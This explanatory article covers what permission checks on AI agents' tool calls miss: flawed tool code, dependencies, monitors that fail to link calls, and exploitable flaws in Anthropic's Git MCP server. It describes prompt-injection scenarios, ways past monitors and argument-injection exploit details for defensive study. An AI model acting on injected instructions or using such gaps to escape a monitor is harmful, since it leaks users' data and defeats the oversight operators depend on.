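# What permission policies for AI agents do not cover: flawed tool code, compromised dependencies and side channels

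## What a permission check decides and what it assumes

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly choosing and calling tools. A tool is a program or service that the agent can call by name with arguments, for example to read a file, query a database or send an email. Since a tool call can delete a folder or make a payment, many agent systems now check each call against a permission policy before running it. The policy is a set of rules that allow some calls, deny others and send the rest to a person for approval. This practice, which includes recording the decisions, is called action-layer governance.

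A permission check decides whether a call may happen. The call's effects depend on the tool's code, the software libraries it uses and the machine it runs on, and the policy normally has no information about any of these. The machine's owner can therefore have their passwords stolen even if every decision was correct under the rules.

Suppose a designer asks an agent to convert a client's photograph from one file format to another. The office's policy lets the agent use its conversion tool, `convert_image`, without asking anyone, which seems reasonable for a tool that reads one picture and writes another. The tool relies on a third-party image library, which has a flaw that can cause it to run instructions hidden in a malformed picture file. The tool also runs under the designer's account, so it can open every file the designer can, including saved passwords.

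### The path of one call

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). A tool server is a program that offers tools over MCP, and the client is the part of the agent application that connects to it.

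Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, defines how a client and a server handle tool calls. The client asks the server for a list of its tools. Each entry contains the tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for the arguments it accepts. The model picks a tool from the list, the client sends the tool's name and arguments to the server, and the server returns a result, which the client passes to the model.

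In the designer's case, the model finds a tool whose description mentions converting images and proposes calling `convert_image` with the path of the client's photograph and a path for the new file. So far the model has only produced text. The proposal then goes to the reference monitor, which enforces the policy and which every call must pass through. The monitor may sit inside the client software or in a gateway between that software and the server, and products such as Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit provide a ready-made one. It can allow the call, deny it or ask a person. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call and that the client software show the arguments before sending them.

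Here the policy allows the call. The tool server receives the request and passes the photograph's path to the image library. The library calls the operating system to open the file, decodes it, and calls the operating system again to write the new file. Each time, the operating system runs its own check, but only of whether the designer's account has access to that file. The server then returns a line of text reporting success, which is added to the model's context, and the model chooses its next step.

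The monitor had little information beyond the request itself. In a sample call from a July post by Model Context Protocol (2026), the web request has the tool's name in a header and the arguments in its body, alongside the name and version of the client program. A monitor can also keep a history and apply rules about sequences of calls. One such rule, from a March post on tool descriptions by Model Context Protocol (2026), blocks tools that contact the outside world once a session has opened private data.

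The request identifies the photograph only by its path, so the monitor receives the file's name but not its contents. The request also omits the version of the image library, the files that the process will open, the network connections it will make and the passwords it can access.

A check at this point still makes sense because an agent's action may be several steps removed from the request that started it, with plans, retrieved documents and model-written arguments in between. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore treats the moment of invocation as a natural unit for analysis, since one can then ask whose authority the call uses, for which task and against which endpoint.

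The check also helps against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the agent reads to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. Language models cannot reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions embedded in a web page, an email or a calendar entry. Suppose the client's email contains a hidden instruction to forward the designer's inbox. If the policy does not allow forwarding, the call fails even if nobody noticed the instruction, whereas a filter that tries to recognise malicious text might miss it.

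### Declared and actual effects

That certainty concerns the call, whereas the harm comes from what the call does. Write *t* for the tool and *x* for its arguments, and let D(*t*, *x*) stand for the declared effects, i.e. those that the tool's description and documentation list. For the designer's call D has two members: read the photograph, write the new file. Let E(*t*, *x*, *s*) stand for the actual effects, where *s* is the version of the code together with the state of the machine, including the contents of its files. The policy approves the call *t*(*x*) on the basis of D. Its approval limits harm only if

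E(*t*, *x*, *s*) ⊆ D(*t*, *x*),

which means that everything the code does is on the declared list.

The condition holds for an ordinary photograph, but for a malformed one E may also contain "read the saved passwords" and "send them to an outside address", neither of which is in D. Let R(*s*) be everything the tool's process can do under its account. As long as the operating system works, E stays within R, but once the code misbehaves there is no tighter limit. The office approved two effects but exposed itself to everything in R, which on this laptop includes access to the designer's documents, the saved passwords and any address on the internet.

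A stricter policy does not fix this, because the decision does not depend on *s*. Suppose the same call is made on two laptops, one with a repaired image library and one with the flawed version. A monitor that receives only the caller, the tool's name, the arguments and the history gets identical inputs from both, so it must return the same answer. Any rule over those inputs either allows the dangerous call or also blocks the tool for the designer with the safe laptop.

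One could give the monitor part of *s*, such as a fingerprint of the installed library, but someone must already have established that software with that fingerprint is sound, and the protection comes from that earlier inspection. The monitor could also open the photograph and check it for anything harmful, but it would then need its own image decoder, which is the kind of code that caused the problem.

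The source of D also matters. An MCP server can annotate a tool with, among other things, four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. Clients use these hints to decide, for instance, whether to skip a confirmation prompt. A tool without annotations counts as one that writes, may make destructive changes and deals with the outside world, which is a suitably cautious default.

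During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the creators of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), wondered what use a client could make of an annotation it cannot trust. The specification now requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. MCP's March post adds that annotations "aren't enforcement", since a server can declare a tool read-only and delete files anyway. It recommends network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee against data theft. The designer's case is worse in one respect, because the developer who wrote `convert_image` described the tool honestly, so trusting that developer would not have helped.

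In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) call the containment condition "tool integrity". A component has tool integrity if it stays within its declared interface and documented behaviour, without side effects such as reading unrelated files or contacting unadvertised addresses. One of their counterexamples is an image-generation add-on with hidden code that reads the user's login key and sends it to a remote server.

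They found that none of the six general defences they examined addresses tool integrity, largely because these systems are designed on the assumption that tools faithfully implement their interfaces. The six include Progent, which enforces programmable rules on tool calls, and CaMeL, which derives the sequence of calls from the user's request alone so that nothing the agent reads later can alter it. Five systems for OpenClaw, an agent framework with many community-written add-ons, partly address tool integrity through measures such as sandboxes and audits. These findings are judgements about the designs, not results of attacks on running systems. Judging the design is arguably enough for the general defences, because a mechanism that never examines or confines a tool's code cannot constrain what that code does.

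Current techniques provide partial containment. Programmers can analyse a tool's code before installing it, though Qu and colleagues point out that this analysis can miss behaviour that is obfuscated or depends on context. A sandbox uses the operating system or a virtual machine to limit what running code can reach, but it cannot stop unwanted actions within those limits. In the notation above, a sandbox shrinks R towards D, and how close it gets depends on how precisely someone can describe what the tool needs.

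Containment also does not guarantee safety. An injected instruction may lead an agent to make a call whose declared effects are harmful, and in that case E ⊆ D still holds. D also includes only the effects someone thought to list, and these rarely include by-products that can reveal information, such as timing or message size.

### What Anderson required of a reference monitor

The term "reference monitor" is more than fifty years old and originally had a stricter meaning. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel that the US Air Force had asked how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. The panel was concerned about legitimate users who write hostile programs. It proposed a mechanism that checks each reference to data or to another program against a list of what the user may do. The panel required that nobody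 be able to tamper with the mechanism, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough to analyze and test completely.

A tool-call monitor differs from this in what it checks. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) has the monitor validate every reference that programs make while they are running. Under that design, the converter's attempt to open the password file would be checked separately, against a list of what the converter may access. A tool-call monitor checks the request that starts the converter but nothing the converter does afterwards, so even if it mediates every tool call, it does not mediate every file access.

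Anderson also pointed out that if a system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and fully testable. The study's example was the Honeywell 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the program had to call on the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off. Declaring the whole operating system to be the monitor would not have solved the problem, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse.

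The designer's laptop has the same structure. The agent can act only through approved calls, but those calls run code that the monitor does not check. Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for all the components that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. A component is "trusted" in this sense if the guarantee depends on it, even if no one has inspected it. For the promise "this agent will only convert pictures", the base contains the monitor and its policy, the tool server, the image library, any packages that the library pulls in, and the operating system. The monitor may be small enough to test thoroughly, but the image library probably is not.

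Even the stricter monitor depended on reliable user identification, physical protection, secure communications and working hardware, which the panel expected other measures to provide.

### The authority a tool holds

If containment can fail, the size of R determines how bad the failure is. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, describes the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They say its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, so the principle assumes that programs will go wrong.

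An office can apply least privilege to the agent but forget to apply it to the tool. If a policy permits only `convert_image`, the agent can call no other tool, but the converter's process still has full access to the designer's account. If the office instead runs the converter under an account that can open only one folder of pictures and has no network access, the flaw remains, but the hidden instructions can at worst damage some pictures.

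The Agentic AI Foundation's guidance on MCP likewise recommends that a server's access token grant access only to what its tools need, and that read and write access be kept separate. It cites GitHub's workflow system for agents, which runs its MCP server read-only, sends write operations through a separate job with its own permissions, and uses a list in a gateway to determine which tools the agent can use.

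Saltzer and Schroeder also asked for a check on every access to every object, and they were wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier answer. An "always allow" button works this way. They also warned that a narrow focus on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, may produce false confidence in the system as a whole. A deterministic policy engine is largely a mechanism of this kind.

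Another problem arises when a program has authority from more than one source. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a commercial computing service. A compiler there (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run) had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep a file of usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

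No check malfunctioned, but the compiler held both its own authority and its user's, and it could not specify which one to use for each file. A confused deputy is a program that, like this compiler, uses its own authority for a purpose that whoever directs it has no right to pursue.

An agent that reads text containing a prompt injection is a deputy of this kind, and so is the image tool. A caller who may write only in the project folder can give the tool a path outside it, and the tool will write there because its own access is broader. A policy that inspects arguments can catch this version of the problem if its author anticipated that path. Hardy found that such rules multiply. The last time he wrote out the conditions under which a program could open a file, they needed fourteen logical operators.

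No argument rule can catch the flawed library, because both paths in the call are acceptable. As Hardy also remarks, anyone who runs a program gives it their authority, which is what makes Trojan horses possible.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies one particular object and authorises its use. A converter whose only access was through a capability for the photograph and another for the new file would have an R almost as small as its D. MCP arguments do not work like this. Tools return identifiers to keep track of things like shopping baskets, and the Model Context Protocol specification states that for authenticated servers such an identifier "is a name, not a capability", and that the server should check the caller's right to it on every call.

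### Four conditions for safe tool use

Secure tool use depends on more than permission. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on the tools and data that agents pick up while running, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) list four conditions for it and argue that breaking any one is enough to cause visible harm. They explain the conditions mostly through attacks. The table restates them for the image tool.

| Condition | What it requires | How the image tool could fail | What a check at call time can test |
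|---|---|---|---|
| Identity integrity | The name leads to the intended tool | Another server offers its own `convert_image` | The name, and the server's credentials if someone registered them earlier |
| Semantic binding (meaning) | The tool's function matches what the user meant | A tool with a similar description publishes pictures online | Whether the call, as described, fits the task |
| Authority bounding | The call uses no more authority than the task justifies | The new file's path lies outside the project folder | The authority requested, but not the authority the process already holds |
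| Implementation integrity | The code that runs is the code the tool should have, and does its job only | The library runs instructions from the photograph | Nothing, from the name and arguments alone |

A tool's name may not be enough to identify it. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), tool names should be unique within one server, but two servers may offer tools with the same name. The specification advises against relying on the name a server gives itself to tell them apart. The monitor can therefore enforce a tool's identity once someone has established it by other means.

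Researchers are actively working on how to match a call to its purpose. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) starts from the premise that a tool should be off limits when the user's request does not justify its effect, even if the tool is perfectly authenticated and well described. In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) apply the idea to individual arguments, comparing each value that confers authority with what the user intended. On their benchmarks, this blocked values that came from a trusted source but that the user had not authorised.

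However, where the system could not trace or resolve a destination, only 46.7% of legitimate tasks succeeded without a person's confirmation, compared with 93.3% when a person confirmed. The main benchmark was synthetic and the experiments supplied the correct intent in advance, so the system may perform worse in real use. Harmful content sent to an authorised destination still gets through.

A permission policy is best at bounding authority, with the reservation in the table. Yang and colleagues model a call as a function of the tool, its arguments and its execution context, which includes things like credentials and accessible resources. The monitor receives the tool's name and arguments, but whoever installed and started the server set most of the context earlier.

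The survey's discussion of implementation integrity covers deliberate sabotage through backdoors and malicious dependencies. An accidental flaw like the one in the image library belongs here by extension, since it breaks E ⊆ D in the same way. Yang and colleagues sort existing defences by the phase they protect. They place lists of approved tools under discovery, when the agent chooses a tool; signed inventories of software components under the next phase, when the system fetches and loads the code; and scoped permissions under invocation, which comes after that.

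The earlier defences and the permission check are both needed. A manipulated agent can do damage even with a tool whose origin is certain. Common package managers let a package run code while it installs, so a malicious dependency can act before the agent makes any call for the monitor to check.

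## Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and its stated limits

Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit on 2 April 2026 as open-source software that checks whether an agent has permission before it uses a tool. It is a good test case because Microsoft has published both an ambitious claim for it and an unusually frank account of what it does not do.

A developer wraps a tool function in the toolkit's `govern()` function and writes a policy in YAML (a plain-text configuration format) or in a specialised policy language, Rego or Cedar. Every call to the tool then goes first to a policy engine, which serves as the reference monitor. If the engine denies a call, the tool doesn't run and the program receives a `GovernanceDenied` error. The toolkit records each decision in an audit log. According to Gitpedia's *Agent governance toolkit*, a copy of the project's README, every layer is optional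 and most teams use only the policy check and the log.

When the tools come from an MCP server, the toolkit sits between the client and that server. Microsoft says in an April post on MCP that the toolkit also scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the model reads them, and inspects the server's responses before the agent receives them. Each log entry is cryptographically linked to the one before it, so changes to old entries can be detected.

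The engine is deterministic, so the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer. Microsoft also tested telling the model to follow safety rules instead. It used 45 adversarial prompts and 15 legitimate ones, and about 27% of the adversarial attempts succeeded. That is a fair argument for having the engine, rather than the model, decide what to allow.

### The cost of a decision

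Microsoft's launch post, *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, states that a policy check takes under 0.1 milliseconds (ms) in 99 cases out of 100. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* explains that this figure covers only evaluating the rules. When several agents exchange messages across a network, verifying a signature adds 1 to 3 ms, looking up a trust score adds up to 1 ms, and the network itself adds 1 to 10 ms. The first contact between two agents takes another 10 to 50 ms. Microsoft tells users to expect 5 to 50 ms for each governed exchange between agents.

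Microsoft gives the 0.1 ms as the full overhead for a single agent in a single process. These delays are short compared with the time a language model takes to respond, but a rule that requires human approval also adds however long the person takes.

### Limits that Microsoft states

The toolkit checks each tool call separately, so if a policy allows both `read_database` and `send_slack_message`, an agent can read the customer list and post it to a public channel without breaking a rule. Microsoft suggests partial measures, such as searching outputs for patterns that look like personal data and capping the number of tool calls. Pattern matching can find a phone number but will probably miss a paraphrased complaint, and a cap does little to prevent a leak that takes only two calls.

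This gap is harder to close because the engine is stateless, meaning that it keeps no memory between calls. Microsoft designed it this way so that an organisation can easily run many copies. It can connect the message to the earlier database read only if another component supplies the history. In April, policies covering whole workflows were still on the roadmap.

The audit log records what the agent attempted and whether the policy allowed it, but does not verify what happened in the outside world. Microsoft's example is a web service that reports success but returns stale data, which the toolkit logs as "action allowed, executed". The April post on MCP says the log also records the "execution outcome", which is consistent with this if "outcome" means only that the call ran. In the case of the designer's malformed photograph, the log would then show one permitted call to `convert_image`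 and nothing about the stolen passwords. Tamper protection would keep that entry intact but would not help an investigator find the theft.

The toolkit also does not track or revoke the credentials an agent receives. If an agent gets a token for sending email during one task and then moves on to a task that doesn't involve email, an attacker who compromises it during the second task gains access to the email account. A rule that blocks the email tool may not prevent this, because code that can read the token may be able to contact the email service directly. Microsoft recommends short-lived credentials from a separate secret manager, which reduce what a misbehaving process can reach.

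By default, the toolkit's policy engine allows every call if no policy has been loaded, although it denies a call if an error occurs while it is evaluating a policy. A developer can therefore add the toolkit to an agent, forget the policy files and still see the agent listed as "governed" on a dashboard.

Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists related mistakes: leaving the toolkit in permissive mode after testing, or registering a tool under an unexpected name so that rules written for the usual name no longer apply. Strict mode addresses both by blocking any call that no rule explicitly allows. Microsoft also mentions in a community post that a typo in a policy file can silently disable every deny rule.

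A valid policy can also be wrong. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) give an example in *Agenra*, a policy language for agents. A task may delete file A once and file B once. The monitor searches its permissions in order, and the first allows one deletion of B while the second allows one deletion of A. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, even though the task allows it. Worse, the agent can delete A again under the second permission, although the task allows only one deletion of A.

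Shivakumar and colleagues also made 67 systematic changes to policies. The software rejected only seven as malformed. Of the other 60, five allowed too much, 22 blocked useful work, two did both, and 31 left the verdicts unchanged. Checking only whether a policy file is well formed would therefore have missed most of the harmful changes.

Even a correct policy leaves a risk that Microsoft includes in its threat model: "External tools or plugins that behave unsafely inside their allowed scope". A tool's actual effects can differ from those it declares. The limitations document classes the toolkit as application-layer middleware, not kernel or hardware isolation, so the launch post goes too far in comparing the policy engine to "the kernel for AI agents".

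### What has changed since the launch

Microsoft wrote its list of limits before version 4.0, so some of those limits may be out of date. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an outside assessment available by September 2026, covers releases up to version 4.1.0. At that point the toolkit was still a public preview and still did not detect when individually allowed actions formed a harmful sequence.

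Rubinlake's list of new features includes key management in protected hardware, verification of Microsoft's identity tokens, and rules that depend on time or cost. None of these would verify outcomes, revoke leftover credentials or change what happens when no policy is loaded. The list covers only highlights, so it may omit smaller fixes. Anyone installing a current version can check the default behavior by loading no policy and trying a call that should fail. Microsoft also provides two commands, `agt doctor` and `agt audit`, for checking whether enforcement is active.

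Rubinlake also reports that an independent team examined the code and published 15 ways to bypass the toolkit, though it judged the architecture sound in theory. The assessment found no documented production deployments.

### The launch claim and what a signature establishes

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, published a list of the ten main risks of AI agents in December 2025. In its launch post, Microsoft calls the toolkit the first to address all ten and matches each risk with a feature. It matches supply chain risks, which enter through third-party software, with plugin signing and the verification of manifests, the files that describe plugins.

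A plugin's publisher uses a private key to compute a signature for the plugin. Before installation, the toolkit checks the signature against public keys the organisation trusts, and it rejects the plugin if the signature is missing or wrong. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact plugin and that nobody has altered it since. This protects against impostors who copy a well-known plugin's name and against tampering with a download.

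A valid signature does not establish that a plugin's code is safe. A publisher can sign a flawed plugin without knowing about the flaw, and attackers have distributed malicious packages with valid signatures. If the designer's office had installed `convert_image` as a signed plugin, the signature would have stayed valid, since the developer was honest and nobody had altered the plugin. The signature might not cover the image library, depending on whether the developer ships the library inside the plugin or leaves the installer to fetch it. Verifying the manifest has the same limitation, because an authentic description can still be incomplete.

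Microsoft concedes much of this in the community post, which lists problems that runtime governance alone cannot prevent. In one example, a dependency update brings in a package with a known critical vulnerability, publicly listed as a CVE, and the agent starts using the package before any security team has reviewed it.

The April post also cites two CVEs from 2025 in MCP software. One lets an attacker who has not logged in run code through MCP Inspector, a program for testing tool servers. The other leaves MCP's Python software development kit (SDK) open to DNS rebinding, in which a malicious web page gets a visitor's browser to contact a server on the visitor's own machine. Microsoft calls them "implementation bugs that require SDK patches" and adds that every layer needs security work, including governance. An attacker who can contact the vulnerable program directly does not need the agent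 to make a tool call, so a policy check on tool calls would not stop the attack.

Yet the same post scores the toolkit against a separate OWASP list for MCP and claims full coverage of seven out of ten risks, including software supply chain attacks and command injection. "Coverage" can therefore only mean that the toolkit has some feature relevant to the risk. The launch claim is defensible in that sense, but the toolkit does not remove all ten risks, and Microsoft itself recommends using other layers of protection alongside it.

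### What four research systems add and assume

Several research groups published systems in 2026 that close some of the gaps in Microsoft's toolkit. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that a document or web page may inform an agent but cannot authorise it to act. The guard translates each proposed call into a standard form that lists the capability, target, expected effect and the material that prompted the call. It then checks whether the user's task or a trusted policy covers the action. It also keeps a history, so it can respond when an agent reads a secret and then tries to send something over the network.

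On a benchmark with 91 attacks, AIRGuard cut the share that succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 36.3% to 5.5%. But it also reduced the share of harmless tasks that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 completed on a second benchmark, from 94% without a guard to 76%.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) focuses on the arguments of a tool call. Approving a command by name does not limit what its options can do, and approving a payment tool does not stop an attacker from choosing the recipient. ToolFence uses a language model to turn the user's request into narrow permissions before the agent reads any untrusted material. If the user asks to pay $100 to BillPay, the permission fixes the recipient, the amount and the number of payments. If an injected instruction then calls for the same payment to Mallory, a deterministic monitor blocks it.

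ToolFence reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, from 21.2% to zero with the model Qwen3-max. The argument checks seem to provide most of the protection. In a different test, with Llama 3.3-70B, removing them raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%. ToolFence is much less effective against attacks spread over many steps, 29.4% of which still succeeded with Qwen3-max. It also failed on a task in which the user's own request identified the attacker's account as a new landlord's, because the monitor had no basis for flagging what the user had said.

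Agenra handles the customer-list problem by labeling data. If an agent combines a confidential report with public text, the result is still labeled confidential, and a rule can forbid sending it outside. The component that makes these decisions runs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs, and Shivakumar and colleagues have proved important properties of the component.

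In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) likewise write explicit rules for combinations of calls. In one example, a database tool and a tool for updating GitHub projects are each acceptable, but the system blocks an attempt to pass records from the first to the second. Their rules gave the right answer in all 20 test scenarios, but they acknowledge that they designed the scenarios and the rules together, which makes the result weaker evidence. When they removed the rules about combinations from a conventional version of the program, it got four of the eight multi-step scenarios wrong.

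Permission policies can therefore link calls, even though Microsoft's toolkit does not. The policies' dependence on correct, non-malicious tool code is harder to remove. The four groups state their assumptions as follows.

| System | What must hold | What falls outside its protection |
|---|---|---|
| Agenra, by Shivakumar and colleagues | Tools perform only their declared effects, and the Python code around the verified core is correct | Timing, hidden reads and faulty redaction |
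| AIRGuard, by Qin and colleagues | The guard can observe each proposed action before it runs | Tool execution that bypasses the agent |
| ToolFence, by Li and colleagues | A trusted controller stands between model and tools, with a reviewed list of the tools' effects | Tampering with the controller or the user's request |
| ToolGuardian, by Ravindran and Deochake | The operating system's kernel, the hardware and ToolGuardian's own enforcement components are sound | Side channels, and any proof that a tool is correct |

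Agenra shows most clearly why the assumption about tools matters, because its core is the most rigorously checked of the four. Shivakumar and colleagues registered a batch-operations tool but declared fewer effects than it performed, and the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion. The proofs were still valid, because they concern the decisions the core makes from the declarations it receives, not whether those declarations are true.

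AIRGuard faces the same obstacle. It can inspect a helper script before allowing it to run, but Qin and colleagues say that if a framework hides side effects inside tool servers, someone must restructure the framework before AIRGuard can enforce a policy there. ToolFence's monitor takes a tool's effects from the reviewed list, so its protection depends on how good that review was. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) write that the governance system they describe does not remove the need for secure tool implementations.

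Agenra and ToolFence handle uncertain outcomes more carefully than a simple log of attempts does. Agenra deducts a use from the agent's allowance before the tool runs and does not restore it if the tool fails. ToolFence reserves a use, counts it as used when a trusted receipt confirms the action, and keeps it on hold if the result is unknown. Either method can stop an agent from repeating a payment that may already have gone through, but neither gives the monitor a list of everything the code did while making the payment.

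### Analysing a tool before admitting it

ToolGuardian is the strongest argument against the view that policy cannot cover what happens inside a tool's code. It checks calls and also analyses each tool before an agent may use it, which gives the policy facts about how the tool behaves.

ToolGuardian first analyses the tool's description, which it treats as untrusted. It then runs the tool and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. Next, it tests the tool in a controlled environment with imitation versions of outside services to determine what data the tool reads, sends and changes. If the source code is available, ToolGuardian also searches it for behaviour that the test did not trigger.

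It converts the findings into short logical facts, including mismatches such as network access that the description does not mention. A solver then applies written rules to these facts. One example rule denies any tool that can both run shell commands and use the network. A tool may be rejected, admitted with restrictions, admitted with a warning, or fully admitted.

Ravindran and Deochake tested this on eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants of real open-source tools. The variants kept the original descriptions, so no one could have told them from the honest versions by description alone. The table shows the rule-based solver's results as evidence accumulates.

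| Evidence available | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 50% |
| System calls added | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 81% |
| Controlled trial added | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 88% |
| Source code added | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 81% |

With descriptions alone, the solver did no better than chance. Watching the tools run improved its results considerably, so a policy can benefit from information about code. With source analysis, the solver caught one more malicious tool but also rejected two harmless ones, because legitimate administrative tools often have powerful capabilities too.

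The accuracy figures overstate how well the solver did because they count any form of admission as acceptance. The solver did not fully admit any harmless tool at any stage. At the most accurate stage, it admitted all eight harmless tools with restrictions, but it also admitted two malicious tools with restrictions or a warning. Safety would then depend on how well those restrictions worked. A sample of 16 tools is also too small to predict error rates across thousands of servers.

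Ravindran and Deochake say that ToolGuardian is not meant to prove a tool correct or guarantee that it contains nothing malicious. A trial run can miss behaviour that appears only with certain inputs, and source analysis is impossible when the publisher does not release the code. They exclude side channels because their monitoring cannot observe them.

All eight bad tools in the test were also deliberately malicious, whereas the flaw in the designer's converter is accidental. In a trial with ordinary photographs, the converter would read one file and write another, as described. Its source code would call a widely used image library and contain no suspicious address or hidden command. Unless the trial happened to include a picture malformed in a way that triggered the flaw, ToolGuardian would probably admit the tool, and the facts it passed to the policy would describe a harmless converter.

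## Flaws in tool code: Anthropic's Git server and scans of thousands of others

Anthropic's official Git server had accidental flaws of this kind. Most software developers use the program Git to record the history of a project's files, and a folder with such a history is called a repository. The server, `mcp-server-git`, gives an agent tools for common Git operations, such as comparing two versions of a file or recording a change. A researcher at the security company Cyata noticed the first problem while reading the code to learn how official servers work, according to the company's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*.

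Cyata reported three flaws in Anthropic's Git server. An attacker without an account on the machine could exploit them through prompt injection, for instance in a project's README file, a bug report or a web page. Cyata sells security products for agents and so has an interest in alarming findings, but the published advisories confirm all three flaws. Cyata's chief executive, Shahar Tal, told The Hacker News that the server is "the one developers are expected to copy", so mistakes in it may well recur elsewhere.

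Suppose the designer's office keeps its website in a repository at `/work/website` and its client contracts in another at `/work/contracts`. The administrator wants an agent to help with the website only. They start the Git server with its `--repository` option set to `/work/website` and write a policy that allows all the server's tools.

### Three limits that the code did not enforce

The `--repository` option was meant to limit the server to one repository. However, every tool call also carries its own `repo_path` argument, and the server used that path without comparing it with the configured one (CVE-2025-68145). The tool's actual effects could therefore extend beyond the declared repository to any other that the server's account could open. An agent that had read a poisoned web page could be working in the contracts repository while the administrator believed it was confined to the website's.

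In the repaired version, the server first resolves both paths, as GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* explains. Resolving a path means finding the real folder it leads to, including through symbolic links, which are entries that redirect to another location. The server then refuses the call unless the requested folder is inside the configured one. It must resolve the paths before comparing them because a link inside the website's folder could lead to the contracts even though its path looks acceptable. Comparing the paths as plain text could also wrongly allow a neighbouring folder such as `/work/website-old`, which begins with the same characters as `/work/website`.

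The server's `git_init` tool, which creates repositories, accepted any folder that the server's account could access (CVE-2025-68143). The administrator might also have assumed that Git tools could only touch existing repositories. Most of the server's other tools had that limit, but they would work on any folder that `git_init` had turned into a repository. An agent could run `git_init` on a folder of login keys and then use the ordinary Git tools to load the keys into the model's context.

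Cyata points out that this alone does not send the keys to an attacker, who would still need a way to get them out. Cyata also found that a series of ordinary Git operations could make a file disappear from such a folder. The maintainers removed `git_init`, saying the server is meant for existing repositories. Removing the tool takes a feature away from users, but it also removes the need for a path check, which a programmer could get wrong.

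The third flaw affected `git_diff`, which compares the current files with another version. An administrator would reasonably class it as read-only. Its `target` argument should name a version, but the server passed the text to Git without checking it (CVE-2025-68144). Git treats an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option, and one option writes the comparison to a file. A call to `git_diff` could therefore overwrite any file that the server's account could write to, usually leaving it empty. The `git_checkout` tool, which switches between versions, also passed unchecked text to Git.

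According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), the repaired server rejects any value that begins with a hyphen, then uses Git to check whether the value names a real version in the repository. It runs the requested operation only if both checks succeed.

MITRE's CVE record (2025) classifies this flaw as argument injection. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) instead describes it as a way to run shell commands. A shell is the program that interprets typed commands, and in shell injection the attacker's text becomes a separate command.

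The distinction affects the repair. Programmers usually prevent shell injection with argument separation, which means passing each argument to the program as a separate item so that no shell interprets the text. The Git server's code already did this, but Git itself treated the text as an option. A developer who followed He and colleagues' main lesson, to avoid the shell, would have left this flaw in place.

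### From the June report to the December repair

Cyata reported the unchecked repository limit and the `git_init` problem on 24 June 2025 through HackerOne, a vulnerability-reporting platform. The next day the report was marked "informative", meaning it had not been accepted as a vulnerability. Cyata then looked for more direct harm, and on 6 July it submitted a second report with the argument injection and a way to run code. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July and accepted it on 10 September. The CVE numbers and the last fixes came on 17 December.

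Sources disagree about which version is safe. The text of OSV's *mcp-server-git has missing path validation when using --repository flag* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, tells users to upgrade to 2025.12.17 "upon release", but the entry's data give 2025.12.18. He et al. also give 2025.12.17. The release list in piwheels' *mcp-server-git*, a page on a Python package index, has no version 2025.12.17 and dates 2025.12.18 to 18 December. Whoever wrote the advisory probably expected the release a day earlier.

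Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server* reports that the flaws affect versions released before 8 December, but no release has that date, and it may be a misprint. Cyata recommends updating to version 2025.12.18 to fix all three flaws. This is sound advice, although `git_init` had already been removed in September.

| Release | Date | What it repaired |
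|---|---|---|
| 2025.9.25 | 25 September 2025 | Repository creation in any folder, by removing `git_init` |
| 2025.12.18 | 18 December 2025 | The unchecked repository limit and the argument injection |
| 2026.1.14 | 14 January 2026 | Adding files from outside the repository |

The second release came 177 days after Cyata's first report. An office that updated in September or November 2025 would still have had two of the three flaws.

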